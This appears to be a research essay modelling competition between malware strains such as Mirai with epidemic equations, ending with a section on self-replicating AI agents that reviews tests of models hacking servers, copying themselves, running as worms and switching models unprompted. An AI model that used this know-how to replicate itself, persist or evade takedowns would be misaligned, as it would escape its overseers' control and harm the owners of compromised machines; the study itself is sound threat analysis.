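A small model shows what a newcomer needs once another strain has settled in. Let S be the fraction of vulnerable machines that are free, A the fraction held by the resident strain and B the fraction held by the newcomer, so that S + A + B = 1. Then

change in A per day = bA·S·A − mA·A − d·A·B

change in B per day = bB·S·B − mB·B + d·A·B

The spread rates bA and bB are how many new infections one infected machine would cause per day if every other machine were free. The loss rates mA and mB cover reboots, repairs and anything else that ends an infection. The eviction rate d is how fast B takes over machines that A still holds.

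The eviction term has a precedent in *Adaptive Mitigation of Multi-Virus Propagation* (2016), which models malware that removes a competitor on installation, so the two never share a host. In that model, the chance of infecting a host also depends on which malware is already there. Setting that chance very low can represent lockout, where a rival has closed the machine to other malware.

Before B arrives, A settles at the level where new infections balance losses. This happens when bA·S = mA, so the free fraction is S = mA/bA. A few copies of B will then grow at the rate

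bB·S + d·A − mB

With a spread rate of 4 and a loss rate of 1 a day for both strains, A settles with 75% of the machines infected and 25% free. The table shows how different newcomers would do. In the last column, B starts on 1% of the infected machines.

| Newcomer B | Growth per day if all machines were free | Growth per day against a settled A | Days to reach half of the infected machines |
|---|---|---|---|
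| Same as A | 3 | 0 | Never |
| Evicts A (d = 0.4) | 3 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Persistence halves its loss rate | 3.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Evicts A and has persistence | 3.5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Spreads twice as fast | 7 | 1 | 5 |

These parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured d for any real pair of strains. The ratio of 4 between spread and loss is at least plausible. Mirai's doubling time of 75 minutes and the 12-hour average duration of router infections in 2018 would give a ratio of about 8, though the two figures come from different years.

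A newcomer identical to A has a growth rate of 3 a day among free machines and zero against a settled A. If the newcomer can also evict A, it displaces A within weeks, although its growth rate among free machines is unchanged. Even an accurate measure of how fast a strain first spreads is therefore a poor guide to displacement.

The advantage of faster spreading also shrinks as B takes over. When both strains have the same loss rate and neither evicts the other, the growth-rate difference is (bB − bA) × S. For the strain that spreads twice as fast, the difference is 4 a day when every machine is free, 1 against a settled A and 0.5 once B has almost replaced A. The advantage of persistence stays at 0.5 a day because it doesn't depend on how many machines are free.

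### Why lockout ties displacement to reboots

If A locks its machines and B has no other way in, d is zero and B can take them only after A loses them. A's numbers then cannot fall faster than A's own loss rate, however fast B spreads.

Herwig and colleagues cited earlier work in which home routers rebooted about once a day in developing countries and once a month in developed ones. If a strain loses machines only through random reboots, it needs at least ln 10/m days to fall to a tenth of its size, where m is the average number of reboots per machine per day. That is about 2.3 days with daily reboots and 69 days with monthly ones. One strain could therefore take days to displace another in some countries and months in others.

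A rival that spreads twice as fast still needs longer than this minimum to reverse a 10:1 ratio. Its advantage in growth rate starts at m and falls towards m/2, so the reversal takes between five and nine days with daily reboots and between five and nine months with monthly ones. If machines never rebooted, the ratio would stop changing once no free machines were left. This happened in Weaver and Ellis's simulated race, where the late worm ended with roughly its starting share.

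A strain that can evict its rival avoids this limit, but it first has to get into the occupied device. A few devices in the 2018 Mirai contest had a second login port that most strains left open, so a rival could enter there. Servers often have more than one flaw, which may be why Kinsing could return within 13 minutes each time 8220 took over a server.

An operator can also lower a strain's loss rate by keeping a list of lost devices and reinfecting them. Suppose A does not survive reboots, but its operator reinfects half of the rebooted machines before any rival finds them. A's effective loss rate is then 0.5 a day instead of 1, the same as if the program survived half of all reboots. The quick returns in the 2018 study suggest that some operators did something like this, which an observer would not learn by studying only the program.

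### What the theory of competing epidemics predicts

In *Winner Takes All*, Prakash, Beutel and colleagues (2012) analyzed competition in which neither strain can evict the other. They define a strain's strength as its spread rate divided by its loss rate, multiplied by a measure of how well connected the network is. For worms that can reach any machine, strength is b/m, the basic reproduction number. They prove that the stronger strain drives the weaker one to extinction, as long as the stronger one could survive alone.

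In the model, a strain that is 50% stronger displaces the other completely, rather than ending up with 50% more machines. A's numbers hold steady only when the free fraction is mA/bA, and B's only when it is mB/bB. Unless those fractions are equal, the two strains cannot both be steady. The stronger strain pushes the free fraction below the level at which the weaker one can replace its losses.

Prakash and colleagues proved that competition on a general network has three possible end states: neither strain survives, only A survives or only B survives. They also showed which one the system moves towards. The proof relies on an approximation that replaces random infections with average probabilities. They also ran simulations, including one on a map of links between 3,995 internet networks and one on a synthetic contact network of 1.6 million people in Portland, Oregon. When the strains had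 strengths of 6 and 4, the weaker one spread for a while and then died out.

The simulations confirm the mathematics, but they rest on the same assumptions. The real examples are less convincing because they use Google search interest in three pairs of products, including Facebook and Myspace, rather than data from malware, and every pair had a clear winner.

The stronger strain can also grow more slowly at first, so the first few days may not show which strain will win. Suppose A has a spread rate of 4 per day and a loss rate of 1, while B has a spread rate of 2 and a loss rate of 0.25. When almost all machines are free, A grows at a rate of 3 per day and B at 1.75, so A takes an early lead. But B's strength, its spread rate divided by its loss rate, is 8, while A's is 4. Once fewer than 37.5% of the machines are free, B starts to gain on A, and it eventually replaces A completely.

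Prakash and colleagues also give an exact formula for the contest when any machine can infect any other. In the notation used here, the quantity

(ln B)/bB − (ln A)/bA

rises by mA/bA − mB/bB every day. The free fraction cancels out, so the formula holds both while the machines are filling up and afterwards. When the two spread rates are equal, it reduces to the earlier rule, with the log ratio changing by mA − mB a day.

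The winning strain may also displace the other slowly. If two strains spread equally well and their loss rates are 1 and 0.99 a day, the natural log of the ratio of their populations changes by 0.01 a day. A reversal from 10:1 to 1:10 then takes about 460 days.

### When both strains survive

The theorem assumes that a machine can carry only one strain at a time. *Interacting viruses in networks* (Beutel and colleagues, 2012) drops this assumption and finds that the stronger strain still eliminates the weaker one, but only if competition between them is above a critical level.

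Prakash (2012), in *Understanding and Managing Propagation on Large Networks*, gives the details for machines that can all reach each other. An interaction factor ε measures how easily a strain enters a machine that already carries its rival, compared with a free machine. At ε = 0 the strains exclude each other completely, and at ε = 1 they ignore each other. If σ1 and σ2 are the strengths of the stronger and weaker strains, and both could survive alone, the weaker one survives when ε is greater than

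(σ1 − σ2) / (σ2 × (σ1 − 1))

For strengths of 6 and 4, the threshold is 2/(4 × 5), or 0.1, so both strains survive if an occupied machine is more than a tenth as easy to enter as a free one. Simulations with 1,000 machines agreed with the formula. For other networks, Prakash conjectures, but does not prove, that the threshold is at most 1/σ2, where σ2 is the weaker strain's strength. Here that limit is 0.25.

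The threshold is much lower when the strains are similar in strength. With strengths of 4 and 3.9, it is 0.1/(3.9 × 3), or less than 0.01. Mirai's descendants shared most of their code and probably had similar strengths. Even a small gap in the usual lockout might therefore have let them coexist, and 8.9% of infected devices in 2018 carried more than one strain.

An interaction factor above 1 would mean that one infection makes the next one easier. Nimda, for example, used back doors that Code Red II had left on infected machines. The formula doesn't quite fit this case, because it assumes that each strain helps the other equally, and Code Red II gained nothing from Nimda.

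Neither paper includes eviction, although Prakash and colleagues cite virus authors who delete other viruses as a motivating example. Adding eviction can let two strains survive even when no machine carries both. For example, suppose A has a spread rate of 4 and B a spread rate of 2, each has a loss rate of 1, and B evicts A at d = 0.8. Once A has settled alone, a few copies of B grow at 0.1 a day, mostly by taking A's machines. Once B has settled alone, half of the machines are free, and a few copies of A grow at 0.6 a day because A finds those machines faster. Neither strain can eliminate the other, and the model settles with A on 54% of the machines, B on 18% and 29% free (rounded).

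A strain that is good at evicting rivals and one that spreads fast can persist indefinitely in the same population of machines. MASUTA and MIORI are only weak evidence of this. MASUTA never shared a device and MIORI was 14 times as widespread, which fits the pattern, but MASUTA's numbers depended heavily on one password, and there is no estimate of how often it evicted other strains.

### Why the winner has not taken all

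In the record, strains coexist much more than one would expect from the basic theorem. Griffioen and Doerr identified 39 strains in six weeks of 2018, and Nokia counted more than 20 botnets competing for Kimwolf's former devices in June 2026. In 2012, one of Sality's two networks was almost ten times as large as the other, and both were still active 14 years later.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that a weaker competitor can survive in a niche where it does better than its rival, that weak links between parts of a network can delay the outcome, and that a competitor takes a very long time to displace one of nearly equal strength. All of these exceptions apply to botnets. Home routers, for example, shield TV boxes from strains that scan the internet at random.

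Mozi and Hajime are the clearest case of separate niches. The daily losses that Böck and colleagues measured give a growth-rate difference of about 0.0007 a day in Mozi's favor. At that rate, Mozi would take 17 years to turn a 1:10 deficit into a 10:1 lead. In the model, persistence like Mozi's gave a newcomer a growth-rate advantage of 0.5 a day, about 700 times as much.

Operators can also keep a losing strain alive. Suppose a strain would shrink by 10% a day on its own, but its operator loads it onto 200 new machines daily. It will settle at 2,000 machines, where the 200 gained balance the 200 lost. The theorem assumes that no machines are added from outside and that spread and loss rates never change. A contest that needs 460 days will not finish if an operator releases a new version every few weeks.

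Botnets break most of the theory's assumptions, so coexistence doesn't refute it. But these exceptions also make the theory hard to test, because almost any lasting mixture of strains can be explained by a niche, nearly equal competitors or an operator's efforts, unless someone measures these factors.

### The recorded speeds

The table gives daily rates for the main cases. "Own growth" is the change in the log of one strain's size, and "difference" is the change in the log of the ratio between rivals' sizes. Where the records give only a rough period, the rate is calculated as if the period shown were exact.

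| Case | Time scale | Rate per day | Kind of growth | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaster's first spread, 2003 | Doubled in 9 minutes | 111, own growth | Free machines | Good for the first phase only |
| Code Red's first spread, 2001 | Doubled in 37 minutes | 27, own growth | Free machines | Good, but another fit gives 23 minutes |
| Mirai's first spread, 2016 | Doubled in about 75 minutes | 13, own growth | Mostly free machines, with help from a loader | Fair |
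| Blaster's decline, 2003 | Halved every 12 hours for four days | −1.4, own growth | Losses before Welchia appeared | Good count, uncertain cause |
| MASUTA in Vietnam, 2018 | 1 day | 1.45, own growth | New niche | Good count for one country |
| Hajime's MikroTik exploit, 2018 | About 1 day | 0.8, own growth | New niche | Good |
| Mirai's cluster 1 giving way to clusters 2 and 6, 2016 | About 2 weeks | 0.1 to 0.33, difference | Change of leader, probably after reboots | Weak: lookups at one provider |
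| Kimwolf's rise, 2025 | Taken as 1 week | 0.2, own growth | Mostly free devices, perhaps some of Aisuru's | Weak |
| Aisuru after RapperBot's fall, 2025 | Taken as 4 weeks | 0.05, own growth | Freed devices and new ones | Weak: estimates conflict |
| hsFAjj against all other mining keys, 2018 | About 5 months | At least 0.01, difference | New routers, takeovers and key changes | Good count, uncertain ownership |
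| Mozi against Hajime, 2022–2023 | 8 months | 0.0007, difference | Separate niches | Good |
| Kinsing evicting 8220, 2021 or earlier | 13 minutes or less | Not applicable | Eviction on one server | Good for that server only |

The fastest rates all come from free machines. The change of leader in October 2016 is the fastest of the contests between rivals, but its rate is among the least certain. Antonakakis and colleagues do not give daily ratios, so the range in the table is based on an assumed reversal from between 2:1 and 10:1. Even the larger reversal could have happened without eviction. If cluster 1's operator had stopped reinfecting devices and they rebooted on average once every six days, the cluster would have shrunk to a tenth of its size in two weeks.

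Blaster's decline shows that a strain can fall quickly without being displaced by another. Blaster declined faster than the model's resident strain could with daily reboots, yet Welchia played no part in the decline. If Welchia had appeared a week earlier, the same curve would have looked like excellent evidence of displacement.

Kinsing's 13 minutes applies to a single server. A strain can evict a rival from one server almost at once and still gain share slowly, because it has to find the rival's other servers. In the 2018 Mirai study, about 28,000 of the 203,920 hosts changed strain at least once in six weeks, or roughly 0.3% of hosts a day. But takeovers in opposite directions cancel out, so if MIORI and JOSHO took equal numbers of devices from each other, the ratio between them would not have changed.

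Researchers could probably get a better estimate than any in the table by using the data from that study to plot the log ratio of two strains for each network, leaving out devices new to both. Griffioen and Doerr published the changing shares of the largest strains, but not their growth-rate differences.

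## Which traits won, and how far this was natural selection

The fastest growth on record came from strains entering machines that no rival held. This suggests that new ways of infecting machines mattered more than fights over occupied ones, but growth alone doesn't show which trait caused it. A strain can gain share because of its code, its operator's servers or the arrest of a rival strain's operator.

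### Traits that nearly every strain had

The traits that Mirai's descendants shared don't explain why some of them grew so much larger than others. *Tracking Mirai variants* reports that most descendants kept Mirai's fast scanner, which other malware families also borrowed. Most also kept guessing passwords, and anyone who used the released code got its routines for killing rivals and closing the usual login port. These traits may help explain why Mirai's family outgrew older ones such as BASHLITE.

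A trait can also become common without helping the software spread. Mirai's code included a list of networks for its bots to skip, among them the US Postal Service's. In the 2018 study, 93% of the hosts whose strain still used the name MIRAI had the list unchanged. Skipping the Postal Service can hardly have made Mirai spread faster. The list probably became common because it came in the same file as the scanner, much as a useless gene can become common because it sits next to a useful one. The code for killing rivals could have spread the same way. Testing this would require comparing otherwise similar strains with and without that code, and nobody seems to have done so.

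### Traits that differed

Of all the traits, new entry methods have the best evidence of helping a strain grow. MASUTA's new password and Hajime's MikroTik exploit each brought rapid growth while the rest of the program apparently stayed the same, so these cases are the closest this history has to an experiment. But much of the growth was into devices that no rival held, and Hajime soon lost its gains. Researchers are also more likely to write about an exploit when infections jump, so failures may be underreported. Mirai's cluster 23 stayed small even though it kept adding passwords. A new method seems to have raised a strain's share mainly when it opened a large group of devices that nobody had locked.

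In 2018, strains quickly returned to devices they had lost, which suggests that operators used saved lists to re-enter them, although nobody has directly observed an operator doing this. Most of Mirai's descendants also inherited the means to keep such a list. If all operators used their lists equally well, each would mostly recover its own devices, and each strain's share would barely change. Re-entry therefore probably helped large strains stay large more than it helped small ones grow.

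Fast reinfection also makes persistence less valuable. On the 2018 averages, a strain that always returned to a router 1.5 hours after losing a 12-hour infection would be running for 12 of every 13.5 hours, or 89% of the time. Surviving reboots would raise that to 100%, which is only one-eighth more running time. Persistence should matter more when an operator is slow or absent. Sality's 23 years are the best evidence for this, but they show long survival, not a large share. Mozi had persistence and no active operator, yet it was not much larger than Hajime.

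The strongest evidence that eviction helped strains win is the server from which Kinsing repeatedly removed 8220, and the strongest evidence against it is TeamTNT, which attacked its rivals openly but remained tiny. One difficulty is that a strain must already be on a machine to delete a rival there, so if the two could have shared the machine, eviction lowers the rival's count without raising the winner's. The winner does get the whole processor and no longer risks deletion by that rival. Eviction may therefore have increased miners' incomes more than their share of infected machines.

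Lockout, or keeping rivals out, should help a strain in theory, but the two strains that seemed to do it best in 2018, MASUTA and SORA, were both small. *Tracking Mirai variants* describes two samples that would have allowed a much better test. They connected to the same control server and had similar settings, but one also contained firewall commands that apparently kept other malware out. An operator could have measured the value of lockout directly by releasing both versions at random and counting the survivors, but no such counts are public.

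Size is the weakest candidate for a winning trait. Larger botnets took over lost devices sooner in 2018, but they had more bots searching for them. The same study found a slight negative correlation (−0.16) between a botnet's size and its growth, which doesn't fit the idea that big botnets grow faster because they are big. It doesn't show that size was a handicap either, because a strain that has just jumped in size will often shrink afterward. Size also can't pass from one infection to the next, since a new MIORI infection inherits only MIORI's code.

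### Exact copies and edited code

Of the traits that may have helped worms and botnets win, new entry methods and re-entry have the strongest evidence, and both depend heavily on people. Operators looked up the passwords and added the exploits, and any list of lost devices was on their servers. This human involvement makes it harder to decide whether the traits won by natural selection.

Of Lewontin's three conditions, inheritance is the easiest to meet, because a worm normally copies itself exactly. Variation is more controversial. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, argue that malware did not evolve in the Darwinian sense. As far as they knew, people had engineered every new virus. Some viruses rewrote themselves as they spread, but this changed only how they looked to antivirus software, not how they behaved. They reason that without variation in behavior,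 no copy can reproduce better than another.

Random errors could in principle supply that variation, but they usually break a program. Iliopoulos and his co-authors note that the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of a program. In the special languages used for artificial-life research, between several percent and tens of percent of random changes leave a working program. They also list a few accidental changes that survived. A corrupted copy of the CIH virus escaped most scanners and could still spread, and an error in Microsoft Word produced thousands of variants of macro viruses, which are carried in documents.

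The CIH case counts against part of Iliopoulos and his co-authors' argument. The error did not change how the virus behaved, but it gave that copy an advantage wherever a scanner was looking for the original. Mirai's strains also differed in behavior, such as which passwords they tried, and they ran at the same time on the same kinds of device. Iliopoulos and his co-authors are right that malware did not generate useful variation by itself, but a population still meets the condition when people supply the variation.

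Family trees show how much of that variation came from editing existing code. In *The tangled genealogy of IoT malware*, Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues (2020) reconstructed lineages from about 93,000 samples and found extensive code reuse. A programmer can combine parts from several families, so branches merge as well as split.

The keys that Mirai strains use to hide their settings also suggest copying. Each key is equivalent to one of 256 values. *Tracking Mirai variants* distinguished 126 variants by their attack methods but found only 31 keys. If 126 programmers had each picked a key at random, there would be about 100 different keys. Some programmers may have favored the same memorable values, but copied code probably explains most of the shortfall.

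Some of the copying may not have been between rivals. The same work reports samples of JOSHO, Cult and OWARI that shared a key and a control server, and concludes that they probably had the same author. In the 2018 contest, Cult took most of its borrowed passwords from JOSHO. If one group ran both, it was reusing its own list, and some of the takeovers between these strains did not take devices from a rival. Separate customers could also have rented the same server, so the link is likely but not certain.

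### Selection on designed programs, or competition between businesses

The best argument for selection comes from effects that no operator intended. Some Mirai strains in 2018 seem to have crashed the routers they ran on, which nobody designs a bot to do. If so, some versions survived better than others for reasons their programmers had not foreseen. Most releases also failed to spread far. Although people wrote all of them, their intentions can't explain which ones did well, since presumably every operator wanted a large botnet. Godfrey-Smith's definition of selection also allows variation to be designed.

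The alternative is to treat operators as competing businesses and their malware as equipment. Trend Micro describes the fighting over routers as a battle for resources among criminal groups. The best argument for this view is that Kimwolf overtook Aisuru in infections in late 2025, but one group probably ran both, so the operation survived a change of program rather than losing to a competitor. Money rather than code also decided some contests, such as the one over MikroTik routers, which faded after the price of Monero fell.

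The disagreement is partly about what to count, but measurement could settle some of it. Suppose strain A has 60% of the infected machines and lacks a certain password, while strain B has 40% and uses it. A month later, each strain has half of the machines, and A's operator has copied the password and sent it to half of A's bots. The share of bots using the password has risen from 40% to 75%. B's growth accounts for 10 points of that rise and copying for the other 25. In this example, selection between strains explains all of B's gain in share but less than a third of the password's spread.

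Nobody seems to have done this calculation for real strains. It would need each strain's share and the fraction of its bots with the trait at two dates. The known cases suggest that copying and editing would account for a large part of the total. Hajime's updates spread new exploits without any bot making more copies of itself than another, and most of the large Mirai strains of 2018 used copied passwords.

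Some operators, such as those of Aisuru and PCPJack, collect reports on how their malware fares against rivals. An operator who uses these reports to keep the best-performing versions acts rather like a plant breeder, but can also add a trait on purpose, without waiting for it to appear.

Selection fairly describes how strains' shares of infected machines changed from one release to the next. Competition between operators explains more of the longer history, including where improvements came from and how they reached rival strains.

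### Arrests and takedowns

Police can make a successful strain fail without any change in its code. RapperBot was as good at infecting video recorders the day after its alleged author was arrested as it was the day before. Its rivals gained because they were still operating. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that they quickly took over the freed devices. A biologist would call this a disturbance, like a fire that clears ground for whatever seeds are nearby.

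*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) describes 25 years of malware as a succession, in which one community of species gives way to another as conditions change. The paper attributes the changes in malware to outside disturbances, competition between malicious programs and the coevolution of malware with antivirus software. Succession is a good description of what follows a takedown, but the newcomers need not be better than the strain they replace.

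Takedowns act as selection if some designs survive them better than others. Sality's peer-to-peer network, for example, was harder to take down than the fixed loading servers of most Mirai strains. But arrests depend on an operator's mistakes as well as the program, so the programs that survived may not have had the safest design.

Operators can also change their own program before a better-protected rival replaces it. Unit 42 found that Kimwolf's developers added a backup on the Tor network in direct response to takedown efforts in December 2025. For such a trait to spread in a biological population, individuals that already had it would have to outlast those without it.

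### What internet providers changed

Internet providers are well placed to apply steady pressure, since over 87% of infected household devices are in broadband networks, according to Çetin and colleagues. They can block the ports that malware uses to get in, or find infected customers and get them to clean up. Blocking Telnet should hurt strains that rely on it and favor those with other ways in. Cleaning up every infection that a provider finds should reduce all the strains it can detect by similar proportions, leaving their shares much the same.

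Noroozian and colleagues compared these measures across 342 providers in 83 countries, using data from January 2016 to May 2020. A network telescope of about 300,000 addresses supplied daily counts of Mirai-like infections. Internet-wide scans showed how many of each provider's addresses accepted connections through services such as Telnet, and the blocklist organization Spamhaus supplied counts of other malware.

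The researchers divided the period into two halves and used regression to test what predicted a provider's average number of Mirai-like infections in the second half. The number of subscribers explained 55% of the variation, but infections could still differ by a factor of 1,000 between providers of similar size. The full model also included the country's level of development, the provider's earlier infections and exposed services, and how far it had reduced each. It explained 84% of the variation among 318 providers.

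More than three-quarters of the providers had fewer devices reachable by Telnet and FTP than before, but those that closed more ports did not end up with significantly fewer infections. However, providers in the top quarter for reducing Windows and other non-household malware had 29% fewer Mirai-like infections than those in the bottom quarter. The difference was 48% for reductions in other malware on household devices.

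Closing ports may still have helped, even though the regression found no significant effect. A rough calculation from the published coefficient for Telnet suggests that closing it on 10,000 connections could have been associated with anything from about a quarter fewer infections to a tenth more. Mirai also closes Telnet on the devices it infects, so some devices that appeared secured may have been infected. The researchers allowed for this when they examined individual providers, but it could still have hidden part of the effect in the regression.

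The study suggests another explanation, that newer strains had moved to other ports. If so, blocking Telnet changed which strains did well, even though it did not reduce the total. That would be the clearest case of selection by defenders in this history. But the study counted all Mirai-like strains together, so it can't show whether strains with other entry methods gained share.

The clean-up results also have problems. The researchers could not see what any provider did, so they treated a fall in other malware as a sign of effort by the provider and its customers. Customers replacing old equipment could have produced the same pattern. The 48% figure is particularly doubtful because the Spamhaus data list Satori separately from Mirai, while Censys counts Satori as a Mirai variant. Some of that correlation may therefore be between two parts of the same family. The 29% figure doesn't have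 this problem, so it is safer.

Infections on one Japanese provider's network fell quickly after several organizations acted. In October 2017 a Japanese research institute noticed a rise in infections and traced it to the provider's network, where a strain called Okiru was exploiting unpatched devices from a popular manufacturer. The institute notified the provider in November, and the manufacturer and Japan's computer emergency team issued public warnings. By February 2018 infections had dropped dramatically, as had the number of devices reachable by Telnet. Noroozian and colleagues suspect that strict blocking by the provider caused the drop but could not confirm it, and patches may also have contributed. They found no other provider where the two declines matched so closely.

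Elsewhere, old methods still work because the weaknesses they exploit have persisted. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. An operator does not need a better program while devices like these remain online, which may be why much of Mirai's original design has survived for ten years.

### Strains missing from the record

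Researchers mostly study strains that grew large, attacked a well-known target or were otherwise conspicuous, so it is easy to mistake a common trait for a successful one. Suppose nine of the ten largest strains can kill rivals. If 90% of all strains ever released could do the same, we would expect nine in ten by chance, and the figure would not be evidence that killing rivals helped a strain grow. To judge a trait, researchers need to know how many strains with it failed, but strains that died after infecting 50 cameras are rarely given a name.

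Collections of malware files don't reliably show how widely each variant spread. *Tracking Mirai variants* has 702 samples of OWARI and 244 of MIORI, but in the 2018 study MIORI was on 34 times as many hosts as OWARI. The number of samples depends on how often programmers compile new versions and how often somebody captures them. Collections of source code leave out even more. *MASCOT* (2025) gathers malware from the code-sharing site GitHub and filters out trivially modified versions. This makes sense for tracing how code develops, but it excludes malware whose authors never published it and hides how often people released near-copies.

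The most serious gap in the record is quiet strains. Noroozian and colleagues chose Mirai partly because it scans more aggressively than other malware and is easier to detect. A strain that scanned little and left its rivals alone could have held many devices without attracting much attention. XCPE never had to scan for its devices, so a network telescope would probably have missed the whole botnet. The record therefore probably makes aggression look more successful than it was.

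## How self-copying AI agents would differ from malware

People wrote every strain of Mirai, picked its passwords and ran the servers that installed it. An AI agent that copied itself could do some of this work. An agent here means a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and work on a task over many steps. Nearly all the evidence on how well agents copy themselves comes from laboratory tests, so estimates of how fast one agent would displace another are even rougher than those for malware.

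### What the tests have measured

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself. These skills include obtaining computing power and a model's weights (the large file of numbers that defines a trained model), installing a copy on a new machine and keeping access to it. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud company.

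According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies and keeping access. These scores are for separate, simplified tasks. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time.

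*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a language model and a harness there, and get the new copy to respond. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, both reached 33%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

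In one trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. But the targets were easy because each had one planted flaw and no defenses, and the agent was given their addresses.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 machines in 15 week-long runs. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines per run and launched working copies on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The setting favored the worm because every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others.

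### Hardware and the speed of copying

The largest model that Air and colleagues copied takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two high-end graphics processors. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy of Qwen3.6-27B made one attempt an hour and succeeded a third of the time, the population would double every 2.4 hours. That is a growth rate of about 7 a day, compared with roughly 13 for Mirai's first spread. But the population could keep growing at this rate only if each copy always had another suitable target. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with the right processors is probably the main bottleneck.

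Large models would also benefit greatly from evicting each other. Two miners can share a server at half speed, but two copies of a 119-gigabyte model would not fit in the 160 gigabytes of memory on those two processors. The theory of competing epidemics predicts that if neither strain can run beside the other, the stronger will eventually eliminate the weaker. Large models should therefore displace each other more completely than attack bots do, though over a small pool of machines.

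The worm that Guan and colleagues built can also run on cheap devices. Copies on machines without a suitable processor use a model running on a machine that has one. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The average doubling time was about 30 hours, but growth was roughly linear at first rather than exponential. In these tests a shared pool of processors answered all the calls, so a real worm that started with only one suitable machine could spread more slowly.

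Under linear growth, a faster-spreading worm can outnumber a slower one without displacing it. Suppose worm A has enough processor time to infect three machines a day and worm B has enough for six, however many copies each has, and both lose 10% of their machines daily. If targets are plentiful, A settles at 30 machines and B at 60, and both persist. Growth would become exponential again if each worm captured more processors as it spread.

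A model small enough for a cheap home device would not need those processors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic with devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) got itself or another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match them by the end of 2026.

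Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the simplified tests left out some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) add that the model in control ran elsewhere and conclude that the experiments do not show self-replication. The controller's location also matters for takedowns, because defenders could cut off a remote controller much as they cut off a botnet's control server.

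Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator to have a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days when no copies were lost, each copy would make about 0.23 new ones a day. If infections lasted 12 hours on average, as Mirai's did on routers in 2018, each copy would make only about 0.12 new ones before it disappeared, and the strain would die out. The strain would survive only if infections lasted more than four days on average. A slow AI worm could therefore depend on persistence to survive, even though persistence did little to increase Mozi's size.

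Other malware would make it harder for an AI agent to run its language model on hijacked devices. Many botnets already compete for Android TV boxes, and if any of them killed processes that use a lot of processor time, as some miners do, a language model would be an obvious target.

An agent can also use a model that runs on somebody else's servers. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents like OpenClaw, an open-source harness that calls a language model over the internet. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one such agent from another. The replication test involved 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. Uploading the text files takes about a second, and the new copy then needs a server and access to a model.

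| Program | Main limit on its spread | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | Finding devices and installing the malware | Doubled in about 75 minutes at first |
| Agents tested by Air and colleagues | Finding servers with suitable processors | 30 to 60 minutes per copy, with a target supplied |
| Worm tested by Guan and colleagues | Model calls needed for each target | Half of a 33-machine network in about five days |
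| Small models on home devices | Weak hardware | Doubling time of days, as estimated by Zhou and Freeman |
| Agents defined by text files | Money and access to a model | About a second to copy the files |

### New ways into machines

Malware strains usually carried a fixed list of ways to break into machines, and they grew fastest when an operator added a new one. An AI agent may be able to add new ones itself. Guan and colleagues' test machines included three with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after their model's training had ended, and the worm had access to public information about those flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, that information included instructions for exploiting them, so in those cases the worm applied a published method rather than discovering one.

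Stronger models can find unpublished flaws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from release in April 2026, could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts an OpenAI test incident that involved a previously unknown flaw with one in which Anthropic's models reached real systems because a misunderstanding left the test environment connected to the internet. None of this involved self-replication, but it suggests that the limitation to a fixed list of entry methods may be temporary.

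An agent that can find weaknesses on its own would displace rival strains from infected machines faster. Most of Mirai's rivals had to wait for a reboot, but an agent could look for a second weakness and evict a strain that was still running. In the two-strain model, a modest ability to evict let a newcomer catch up with the resident strain in 15 days.

The same ability would shorten the time an agent has a niche to itself. MASUTA used a new password and had the devices it opened largely to itself, at least until a rival copied the password. If rival agents can find the same weakness within hours, the first to find it gains much less. Agents running on the same few models may also tend to find the same flaws. They could then all infect free machines quickly but displace one another slowly, because their growth rates would differ little.

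### Who produces the variants

Programmers supplied nearly all of malware's useful variation, but a language model can also change code with a purpose. Several times, the worm that Guan and colleagues tested rewrote parts of itself after failing to break into a machine or install a copy. Because the worm installs its own code on each new machine, later copies could inherit such a change without anyone releasing a new version.

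Agents may also replace the model they run on. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that agents did this unprompted in tests by the security lab Irregular. The text files of an OpenClaw-like agent are even easier to change. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that such agents can mutate freely and still work, and can also split and combine.

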